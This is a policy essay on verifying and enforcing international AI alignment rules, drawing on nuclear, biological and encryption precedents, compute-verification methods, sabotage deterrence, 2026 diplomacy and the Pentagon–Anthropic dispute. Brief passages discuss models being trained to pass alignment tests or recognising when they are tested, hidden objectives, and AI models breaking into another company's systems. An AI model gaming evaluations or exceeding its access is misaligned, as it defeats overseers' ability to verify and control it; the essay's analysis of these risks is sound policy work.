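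The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it from the start. Its Biopreparat programme employed more than 50,000 people and produced large amounts of anthrax and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed bad meat. Western intelligence agencies learned the programme's true size only when one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted the violation and promised to end it, but nobody went to prison.

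Governments spent a decade trying to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. By 2001 they had a draft protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and accept visits. The United States rejected it. American officials feared for companies' trade secrets, and the American negotiator argued that a cheater could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities" (quoted in Wasil et al.). Supporters thought that some inspection was better than none. The treaty still has no inspectors, so nobody has a reliable count of violations.

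### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, governments did most of the advanced work on it. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. *Restricting dangerous research* credits RSA, a practical version published in 1978, with ending the American government's near-monopoly on the best civilian methods.

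This worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. According to Vermeer, the agency failed to get the government to stop funding the research, then tried to restrict it under arms export law. In 1979 it began talking to academics instead, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review of new work. That arrangement lasted until banks, shops and ordinary internet users also needed encryption.

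By the early 1990s, American companies needed an arms export licence to sell strong encryption abroad. They could usually get permission for products with keys of no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key in eight days by trying possible values on his institute's computers. Breaking a 128-bit key the same way would have taken 2^88, or about 3 × 10^26, times as long.

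Anyone could check the limit by counting the bits, but it was almost impossible to enforce against someone who gave software away. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters also printed the program's source code in books, which they could export without a licence, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

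The government also tried to build its rules into hardware. In 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while two federal agencies each held half of a spare key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how users could keep their calls encrypted but stop the police from decrypting them. To find the right spare key, police needed a block of data that the chip sent with each call, and the receiving chip checked that block with a code only 16 bits long. A user could try random blocks until a fake one passed, which took about 65,536 attempts on average, or 42 minutes. Few people bought phones with the chip, and the government soon abandoned it.

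Finally, the export rules faced a constitutional challenge in the US courts. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and he sued in 1995 after the State Department told him that he needed a licence. In May 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled by two to one that source code like his was a form of expression, and that making him ask an official before publishing it violated the right to free speech. The court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Companies could then sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a single review, and programmers could publish source code after notifying officials.

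Vermeer concludes that the controls probably limited the spread of strong encryption, but that people determined to get it, including those the NSA worried about most, still could. There is also some evidence that American companies lost sales to foreign rivals. In 2015, after the rules that created weak "export-grade" encryption had ended, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using it.

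### Where AI fits

Five features explain much of the difference between these outcomes.

| Feature | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Encryption | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium, enriched uranium | Some ingredients | No | No | Chips |
| Few suppliers | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, for chips |
| Visible facilities | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely | No | Large data centres |
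| Test for what is forbidden | Measure the material | Analyse the chemical, check the amount | Mostly a question of purpose | Count the bits in the key | None for alignment |
| States' interest in complying | Strong for most | Strong for most | Mixed | Weak outside the US | Mixed |

Encryption had the simplest test of these technologies, but the controls on it still failed. Similarly, a regulator that could measure alignment perfectly would still need some power to enforce the test on the people required to pass it.

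Chips could provide that hold over anyone who trains a large model. Their supply is in one way easier to control than the nuclear trade. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that chips are not like plutonium, because smugglers get around the controls, rivals can learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

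The last of these objections is the most serious. The IAEA has defined a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kg for about half a century, because the physics of a chain reaction doesn't change. The equivalent quantity for AI could shrink a hundredfold in two years if training efficiency keeps improving at Ho's best guess of tenfold a year. The critics add that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually, which makes it harder to say how many chips are too many. They would rather work through bodies like those that set aviation standards and approve medicines.

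Baker is more hopeful about inspecting data centres. He did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI, but his evidence comes from treaties that governments accepted. The United States and Russia told each other where their nuclear missiles were. They also let inspectors count a missile's warheads under a soft cover that hid the design. Baker argues that chip inspections could face problems no worse than missile inspections did, provided that researchers first develop secure and affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing private data. He also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand, as the IAEA expanded its inspections from research reactors to all declared sites and then to secret ones.

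Negotiating international controls, as governments did for nuclear technology, may be too slow for AI. Seven years passed between the first American proposal for international nuclear control and the speech that started serious talks, and the IAEA's founding statute took effect another four years later (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*). Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match the hacking skills of the best closed ones. A faster negotiation would not necessarily produce better rules, either. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that governments adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof ones available.

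Model weights are much more like encryption software than like plutonium. Inspectors can verify that a chemical shell has been destroyed, but not that every copy of a file has been deleted. Vermeer therefore warns against rules that depend heavily on controlling weights. The comparison isn't exact, because the encryption program PGP fit on a floppy disk and ran on a home computer, while the largest open-weight models need dozens of expensive chips, which gives governments some control over who runs them.

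An American ban on publishing weights would also invite a lawsuit like Bernstein's. The government could argue that the judges protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and that people can't read a trillion weights that way. A developer could reply that researchers learn a great deal from studying published weights. The Bernstein ruling was withdrawn, so it would not bind a court.

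Inspectors cannot measure alignment the way they can weigh plutonium. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a country can run a nuclear power station without making bomb-grade material, so inspectors have a physical difference to check. They see no such difference between peaceful and harmful AI, since a model that helps chemists find medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Aligned and misaligned models are not physically different either, so Baker's inspectors could confirm that a company had declared all its training runs without learning whether any of the resulting models would obey the limits set for them.

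In this respect AI most resembles biology, where the same equipment serves peaceful and military purposes and much depends on intent. Inspecting AI is harder still, because a developer may not know what its model will do, whereas a scientist working with anthrax knows what it is for. The 2001 argument over biological weapons inspections would probably return in any negotiation over alignment. Some governments would say that imperfect inspections deter cheating and build trust, and others would say that they reveal secrets and give false confidence.

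The most hopeful difference is that a government that secretly builds a misaligned AI may be among its victims, whereas one that secretly builds a bomb gains a weapon it can control. Rivals can therefore have reason to help each other with safety. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States told the Soviet Union about the idea of electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But fear of a rival can outweigh a danger at home. Biopreparat continued for more than a decade after anthrax killed Soviet citizens in Sverdlovsk, and Alibek later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were also running a secret programme.

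## Could countries enforce such a rule on one another?

A country that makes its developers align their models may slow its developers down while a rival's continue at full speed. A national regulator can fine a company that cheats, but no authority can do the same to the United States or China. The United Nations Security Council comes closest, but both countries can veto its resolutions.

The fear of falling behind already affects domestic law. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes American lobbyists who argued that strict safety rules would give China the lead. Chinese officials also backed away from stricter proposals, amid arguments that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

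A treaty may not be necessary if one country controls all frontier AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that American law might be enough for a while if chip controls preserved the US lead and American developers kept their model weights very secure. But less than five months after an American order restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5, the Chinese company Moonshot matched that model's hacking ability, so American law alone can't cover the most dangerous models for long.

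Countries would have to agree on a rule, detect violations and respond to them. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare these steps to taxation. A legislature defines taxable income, employers withhold tax from wages so most people have no chance to evade it, and auditors look for evasion. Between countries, the nearest equivalent of withholding is controlling who gets advanced chips.

### Why detection has to be quick

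Suppose two countries each gain 90 a year while both require alignment, and 80 a year while neither does. If one secretly drops the requirement, it gains 110 a year until the other finds out and drops it too. If detection takes one year, the cheater gains an extra 20 and then loses 10 a year after the agreement collapses, so it loses overall only if the agreement stays broken for more than two years. If detection takes three years, the agreement has to stay broken for more than six.

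This example assumes that the other country can catch up. If a few years of cheating gave one country a lasting military lead, the threat to end the agreement would hardly deter it. Governments that expect AI to have such large effects will want strong verification before they sign.

### What each method would catch

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres, and a way to evade each. The table lists the main methods, along with further methods from Baker and colleagues and from Scher and Thiergart.

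| Method | What it could catch | How a state might evade it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Large secret data centres | Build underground and pump the heat into a lake | Available |
| Energy monitoring | Sites that use as much power as a large cluster | Put the data centre inside a power station | Available, but imprecise |
| Customs and bank records | Large purchases of chips | Use shell companies or make chips at home | Available |
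| Chip register with inspections | Chips missing from a declared site | Hide chips before they enter the register | Available if the country admits inspectors |
| Re-running samples of training | False records of a declared training run | Design data to fool a partial check | Needs research |
| Reports from the chips | Use beyond an agreed limit | Alter the firmware | Needs years of development |
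| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that employees know about | Keep the group small and intimidate it | Available |

A country can monitor others with satellites, customs records and spies without asking their permission. These methods work best against large projects, but they reveal little about what a known data centre is computing.

Scher and Thiergart, like Barnett, would put most of the effort into tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings. Inspectors could start immediately, using existing technology, by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They would need access to the sites to do this.

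Counting chips doesn't show how their owner uses them. Inspectors would also have to account for the chips' time, and a secret training run may take up very little of it. By Epoch AI's estimates, China had computing power equal to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Over 100 days, those chips would provide 200 million chip-days, of which a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 2.9 million, or 1.5%. Inspectors would have to account for 98.5% of the time to rule out one such run. If better training methods cut the computing needed tenfold, they would have to account for more than 99.8%.

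Software can help identify what a chip is doing from its power use and network traffic. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, such software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in data centres whose owners cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work. Even if it remained 95% accurate, with the same error rate for training and other jobs, it would wrongly flag about 500 of every 10,000 jobs that were not AI training.

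### Re-running part of the training

A developer normally saves copies of a model during training. An inspector could choose two successive copies, start from the earlier one, repeat the training on the recorded data and check whether the result matches the later one. A mismatch would suggest that the developer had falsified the records.

Suppose the developer divides its records into 10,000 segments and falsifies 100 of them. An inspector who re-runs 300 segments chosen at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. Re-running 300 segments takes 3% of the original computation. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, about 870 H100s would need 100 days to do this.

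The hard part is finding 870 chips that both countries trust. The inspector needs the model and its training data, which the developer's government will want to keep secret, and each side may suspect the other of planting a back door in the hardware. Repeating a calculation on AI chips can also give slightly different results, because the chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The inspector has to allow for these differences, and a cheater could try to hide small changes within that allowance.

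Chips could instead report violations themselves, as a guarantee processor or an on-chip meter would. The closest precedent Wasil and colleagues give is a set of Nvidia graphics cards from 2021 that slowed down when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia then accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and miners eventually got around it on the others. A government with its own chip laboratories would be much better equipped to defeat such controls than the miners were.

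### People who talk

Interviews and whistleblower programmes can reveal violations that no sensor would detect, such as a decision to falsify an alignment test. Their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If 500 people know, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one will do so that year is over 99%, compared with about 39% if only 50 people know.

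The Soviet government hid the true size of its biological weapons programme for years even though more than 50,000 people worked on it, which suggests that 1% may be far too high for a state that can imprison its critics. AI researchers move between companies and countries more freely than Soviet biologists did, but a government could restrict their travel once it had something to hide.

Because every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One uses security features inside chips. Two use separate devices, one to intercept the data passing between chips and the other to measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Each layer is meant to be strong enough to verify compliance by itself once fully developed.

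Suppose each of the six layers has a 50% chance of catching a violation and they fail independently. All six would then miss it only 1.6% of the time. But only the three that rely mainly on people are close to ready, and all three would miss it 12.5% of the time. These three could also fail together if a state kept a project small and frightened everyone involved.

Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the chip and device layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. But they think engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. That would be much faster than waiting for companies to replace their chips with ones that have built-in meters, which may not be common until the 2030s.

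### What inspectors would learn about alignment

Most of these methods measure the amount or type of computing. Scher and Thiergart would prefer countries to approve dangerous development on the basis of a safety case, but they analyse limits on training compute instead because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough. Baker and colleagues warn that a technical rule may not achieve its purpose even if inspectors can verify compliance perfectly.

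Countries could still verify each other's compliance with a rule that requires alignment tests. An inspector could use attestation to check that an agreed test ran on the model in use, without either country showing the other its weights.

This arrangement would make it easier for developers to prepare a model for the tests, though. To protect its secrets, a country would probably insist on approving the test software before it ran, and the model's developer could then train it on similar questions. A national regulator can prevent this by keeping its tests secret. The countries could make cheating harder by agreeing on a large collection of tests and choosing some at random on the day, but that wouldn't help against a model that recognises when it is being tested.

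Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help anyone violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems with a few years of work, but it may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. To rely on such refusals, a government would already have to know that the systems were aligned, which is what it set out to verify.

### An inspection agency

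Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would promote research, share its benefits and monitor safety. It could grow out of the national institutes that already test models, and later try out inspections of data centres. National regulators would license developers, and the agency would check that the regulators were doing their job.

Aviation offers a precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines properly. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. Developers' ability to sell their models abroad could similarly depend on whether an AI agency had certified their country.

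This works well if the national regulator is weak or careless, but less well if the government itself is the violator, because the regulator will help conceal the violation. An agency could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation, so it would not have to prove what the inspectors would have found. But it would still depend on its members to impose a penalty. A new agency would also take a long time to build. Belfield thinks his proposals could take years or decades.

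### Chips for members only

Belfield would back the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. The restriction would give countries a reason to join and provide a penalty that didn't require new sanctions.

The threat is strong against a country that wants chips and can't make them, but weak against the United States, which has 72% of the world's AI compute and controls much of the supply. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory withhold machines and chips from American companies, but both depend on American military support. A treaty that penalises only the countries outside the supply chain may look to those countries like a way to preserve American dominance.

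China may also value access less than it used to. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they could buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own industry. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, China would gain a lot from better chips, but its leaders may rather wait than depend on a supplier that can cut them off. The offer might be more attractive if the United States relaxed its controls in return for verification, which Baker and colleagues say would also benefit chip companies.

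### A club of allies

Allied countries could start without China. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in one joint project, beginning with a pilot and leaving agreements with adversaries until last. Allies already share military secrets, and members of a single project would have less reason to skip alignment work because they would no longer be competing with one another.

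A single, secure American-led project to build the world's most powerful AI would not remove the competition with China and might intensify it. Chinese officials would have little reason to believe the project was mainly about safety. It would also leave fewer independent researchers to notice its mistakes. A looser club of countries that recognised one another's tests and refused to buy uncertified models would be less threatening and easier to join later, but its members would have less control over each other's developers.

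### Threatening sabotage

The most confrontational proposal needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and this threat is meant to deter any state from trying. The rivals might start with covert cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, attack power supplies or even bomb data centres.

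Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that the major powers are already in roughly this position, because data centres are large, vulnerable and hard to hide. Their proposal has the advantage of not depending on trust. It could also make inspections more attractive, since a government might rather admit inspectors than risk an attack based on a rival's guess.

But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to happen before the dangerous model is finished, which could leave very little time. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has enough chips to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two days, and a run 50 times larger in about 100 days. A developer that keeps copies of its model elsewhere can also restart after an attack. The threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to build data centres underground and spread training over many sites,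 which would make inspections harder.

There is also no obvious line that a state must not cross, so rivals might attack a harmless project or let a dangerous one continue. A state could mistake a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by another government and retaliate. The threat of attack is also poorly suited to enforcing alignment, because a foreign spy can see that a model is powerful more easily than whether it is aligned. An aligned model might frighten a rival more than a misaligned one, since its owner could control it.

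### Where diplomacy stands

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request is sensible even for people who oppose a slowdown today, because governments can't choose one later if nobody has built the means to verify it.

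On September 21, leaders from more than 20 countries issued a declaration calling for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, but France did not sign it, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. In November, France organised its own declaration.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration had no means of enforcement. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

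The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. That is a good argument for an agreement that includes the two countries with the most computing power. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), Britain wants to take international AI standards in 2027 to the G20, which includes both countries.

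During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". China's state news agency, Xinhua, still called it artificial intelligence in its short announcement, *Urgent* (2026).

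The channel could be useful without any inspectors. If an American model broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a quick warning could stop Beijing from treating it as an attack by the US military. But OpenAI took a week to discover that incident, and a government can't warn another about an incident it doesn't know about. A week before the November summit, Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by the eve of the summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

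When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). America's new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day. Bessent announced afterwards that the presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, because a satellite can't show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation before approving it.

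Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. On November 23, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). If countries met his deadline, the overseers would have to start with chip counts, site visits, interviews and intelligence gathering, because the more advanced methods would probably not be ready.

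## Can governments be trusted with these powers?

Officials who can inspect a developer, cut off its chips or shut down its model could use those powers to punish a company that has annoyed the president. The powers would outlast the government that created them. If each president had a 10% chance of abusing them, there would be about a 41% chance that at least one of the next five would do so. Critics fear that governments would define alignment as obedience, exempt their own systems, favour some companies, and intrude on privacy and free speech.

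### Whose limits?

Aligned AI respects the limits it is meant to respect, but that definition doesn't specify who sets them. A government could require loyalty to itself, as China does when it tests chatbots for answers that undermine the state.

The danger is greater with AI agents than with chatbots because agents can carry out orders. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks to do this, and some of those people refuse. In August 1991, a coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building. AI agents that obeyed every order would remove that check, and would do so more completely as developers got better at alignment.

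Supporters of regulation can reply that a law could require an agent to stay within its authorisation, report truthfully what it did and leave outsiders' computers alone, without dictating the model's opinions. Those requirements could stay the same whichever party is in office. Keeping the government out doesn't solve the problem, because a few executives, whom voters can't remove, then choose the limits.

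This reply is convincing only if legislators keep the list short. The American purchasing rules of July 2025 already require "ideological neutrality", so some official has to decide what counts as neutral.

### The government's own systems

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. The Act therefore doesn't cover software used only to select bombing targets, although it classifies software that screens job applicants as high-risk. A company that sells a model to the public still has to meet the Act's requirements for that model.

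One reason for such exemptions is that test results could show an enemy how to defeat a weapon. Armed forces also want reliable systems, since a drone that ignores its limits might attack its own side. A Pentagon directive from 2012, updated in 2023, required designers of autonomous weapons to preserve "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". However, the Pentagon wrote that rule for itself and can change it, and the directive allowed a senior official to waive the required review in urgent cases.

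When America's secret nuclear weapons programme supervised itself, several of its plants badly contaminated the surrounding land. The FBI raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, in 1989. Congress had created an independent safety board in 1988, and its staff can enter these secret sites. The board can only make recommendations, but it shows that a government can keep secrets and still admit outside inspectors.

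### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government punished a developer for limiting what the military could do with its model. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. They were only contract terms, because the company could not enforce them technically or see what the military did with Claude.

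On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree and threatened to label it a "supply chain risk" if it didn't. The term refers to suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger and an indispensable supplier.

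Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. In March, Hegseth formally applied the label under two laws.

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their commanders should decide how to fight, within the law. Writing for the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company is free to decline the government's business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. A commander with ten AI suppliers would also struggle to plan around ten different lists of forbidden uses.

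Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law predated the much more intrusive monitoring that AI made possible. It offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The point about weapons was partly a claim about alignment, because the company said it knew how its model could fail. A regulator that wanted aligned AI would want developers to give warnings like this.

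Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the label. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The only analysis behind the label was a four-page memo, mainly about the risk that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In court, the government offered no evidence that the company could do this to a model already in use. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

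On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The court had refused to suspend the label in April. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it thought a financial loss to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military purchasing during a war.

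In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by mid-November. Morse thinks the court will probably agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but it can't stop its contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

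The appeals court's reasoning could apply to developers other than Anthropic. At a hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the company might be enough to justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and nobody can yet rule out a hidden objective in any frontier model. If such a risk is enough to justify a penalty, officials can penalise whichever developer they choose. A legal duty to be "aligned" would give a regulator the same freedom if the law included no test for alignment.

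The technology trade association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves government contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. Anthropic could afford to resist. In November it sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026). A small developer that depended on military contracts might have dropped its limits within the three days.

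### Capture and favouritism

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" just after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked for strict limits on the same day. Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had already adopted some of his proposals voluntarily (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). That may show sincerity, but it also means the rules would cost Anthropic less than they would cost a rival starting from nothing.

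Some supporters of regulation share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants AI regulated but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Sacks would rather rely on product liability than official approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Incumbents would then have no licence to protect them. But lawsuits can't deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

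In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the lack of a regulator makes capture easier. His evidence is the June order that led Anthropic to shut down two models. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the order followed within about a day. According to Anthropic, the order gave no specific details of the government's concern.

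Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also develops competing models. There is no evidence that Jassy acted to hurt a competitor, and he may have been right to raise the alarm. But the public cannot know whether anyone independent checked the claim before the government acted on it. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with its own budget, emergency powers designed for AI, protections against capture, and the same process for every developer.

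Rasser is right that closed-door decisions favour companies whose executives can call a cabinet member. But fixed procedures alone don't prevent regulatory capture. From 1935, American trucking companies needed a federal commission's permission to enter the interstate market, and existing companies could formally object to new ones. After Congress made entry easier in 1980, the number of licensed companies more than doubled within ten years. An AI agency could reduce this problem by ignoring competitors' commercial objections and having its own staff reproduce any safety problem a competitor reported. Reproducing a known way around a model's safeguards might take only a few hours, so this check would be practical even in an emergency.

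### Surveillance and published code

To enforce limits on computing power, officials would need to know who uses large numbers of chips, and perhaps what they use them for. Governments often find new uses for such information. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress made it easier for investigators to obtain business records in terrorism cases. The government secretly used that power to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, a programme that Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, revealed in 2013.

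Bernabei and colleagues expect companies to resist having their chips monitored, even if the reports reveal nothing private. In 2016 Apple refused to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, arguing that this would endanger its other customers. The FBI then paid someone else to break into the phone, so no court in that case decided whether the government could force a company to help.

Supporters can reply that inspectors already visit banks and chemical plants, and that only a few companies train frontier models. If the rules covered only those companies, most people would never deal with an AI inspector. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in, but that they can get one by showing they chose the site under a neutral plan. Applying the same rule to data centres would allow random inspections while making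 it harder for officials to single out a critic.

A ban on publishing model weights would raise a different problem, because the withdrawn Bernstein ruling treated source code as speech. Another appeals court took a narrower view in 2001, when it upheld an order barring a magazine from publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges agreed that code was speech but allowed the government to regulate what the code does when run. A ban based on a model's tested ability to cause harm would therefore have a better chance in court than one based on the opinions the model expresses.

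### Legal limits on an American regulator

An American agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Since 2024, federal judges have interpreted unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reading. They also expect Congress to have clearly authorized any agency decision of great economic importance. The government conceded before Lin that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the June letter restricted nearly all foreigners, though the rule it cited was about military-intelligence users from certain countries. An agency that tried to enforce alignment under laws written for other purposes would probably spend years in court, so enforcement needs its own statute.

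The Constitution also guarantees due process. Before labeling an American company a security risk, officials normally have to warn it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, at least in writing. This makes decisions fairer and more accurate. Lin found that Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about its access to Claude if anyone had asked. In a real emergency, officials may act first and hear from the company afterwards. A regulator would need to do this if a model were attacking hospitals.

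The First Amendment forbids officials from punishing a company for criticising them, and it limits what a law can make companies say. In 2024, an appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they dealt with categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A law is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge if it requires developers to report facts, such as test results and incidents, than if it requires them to give their views on disputed questions.

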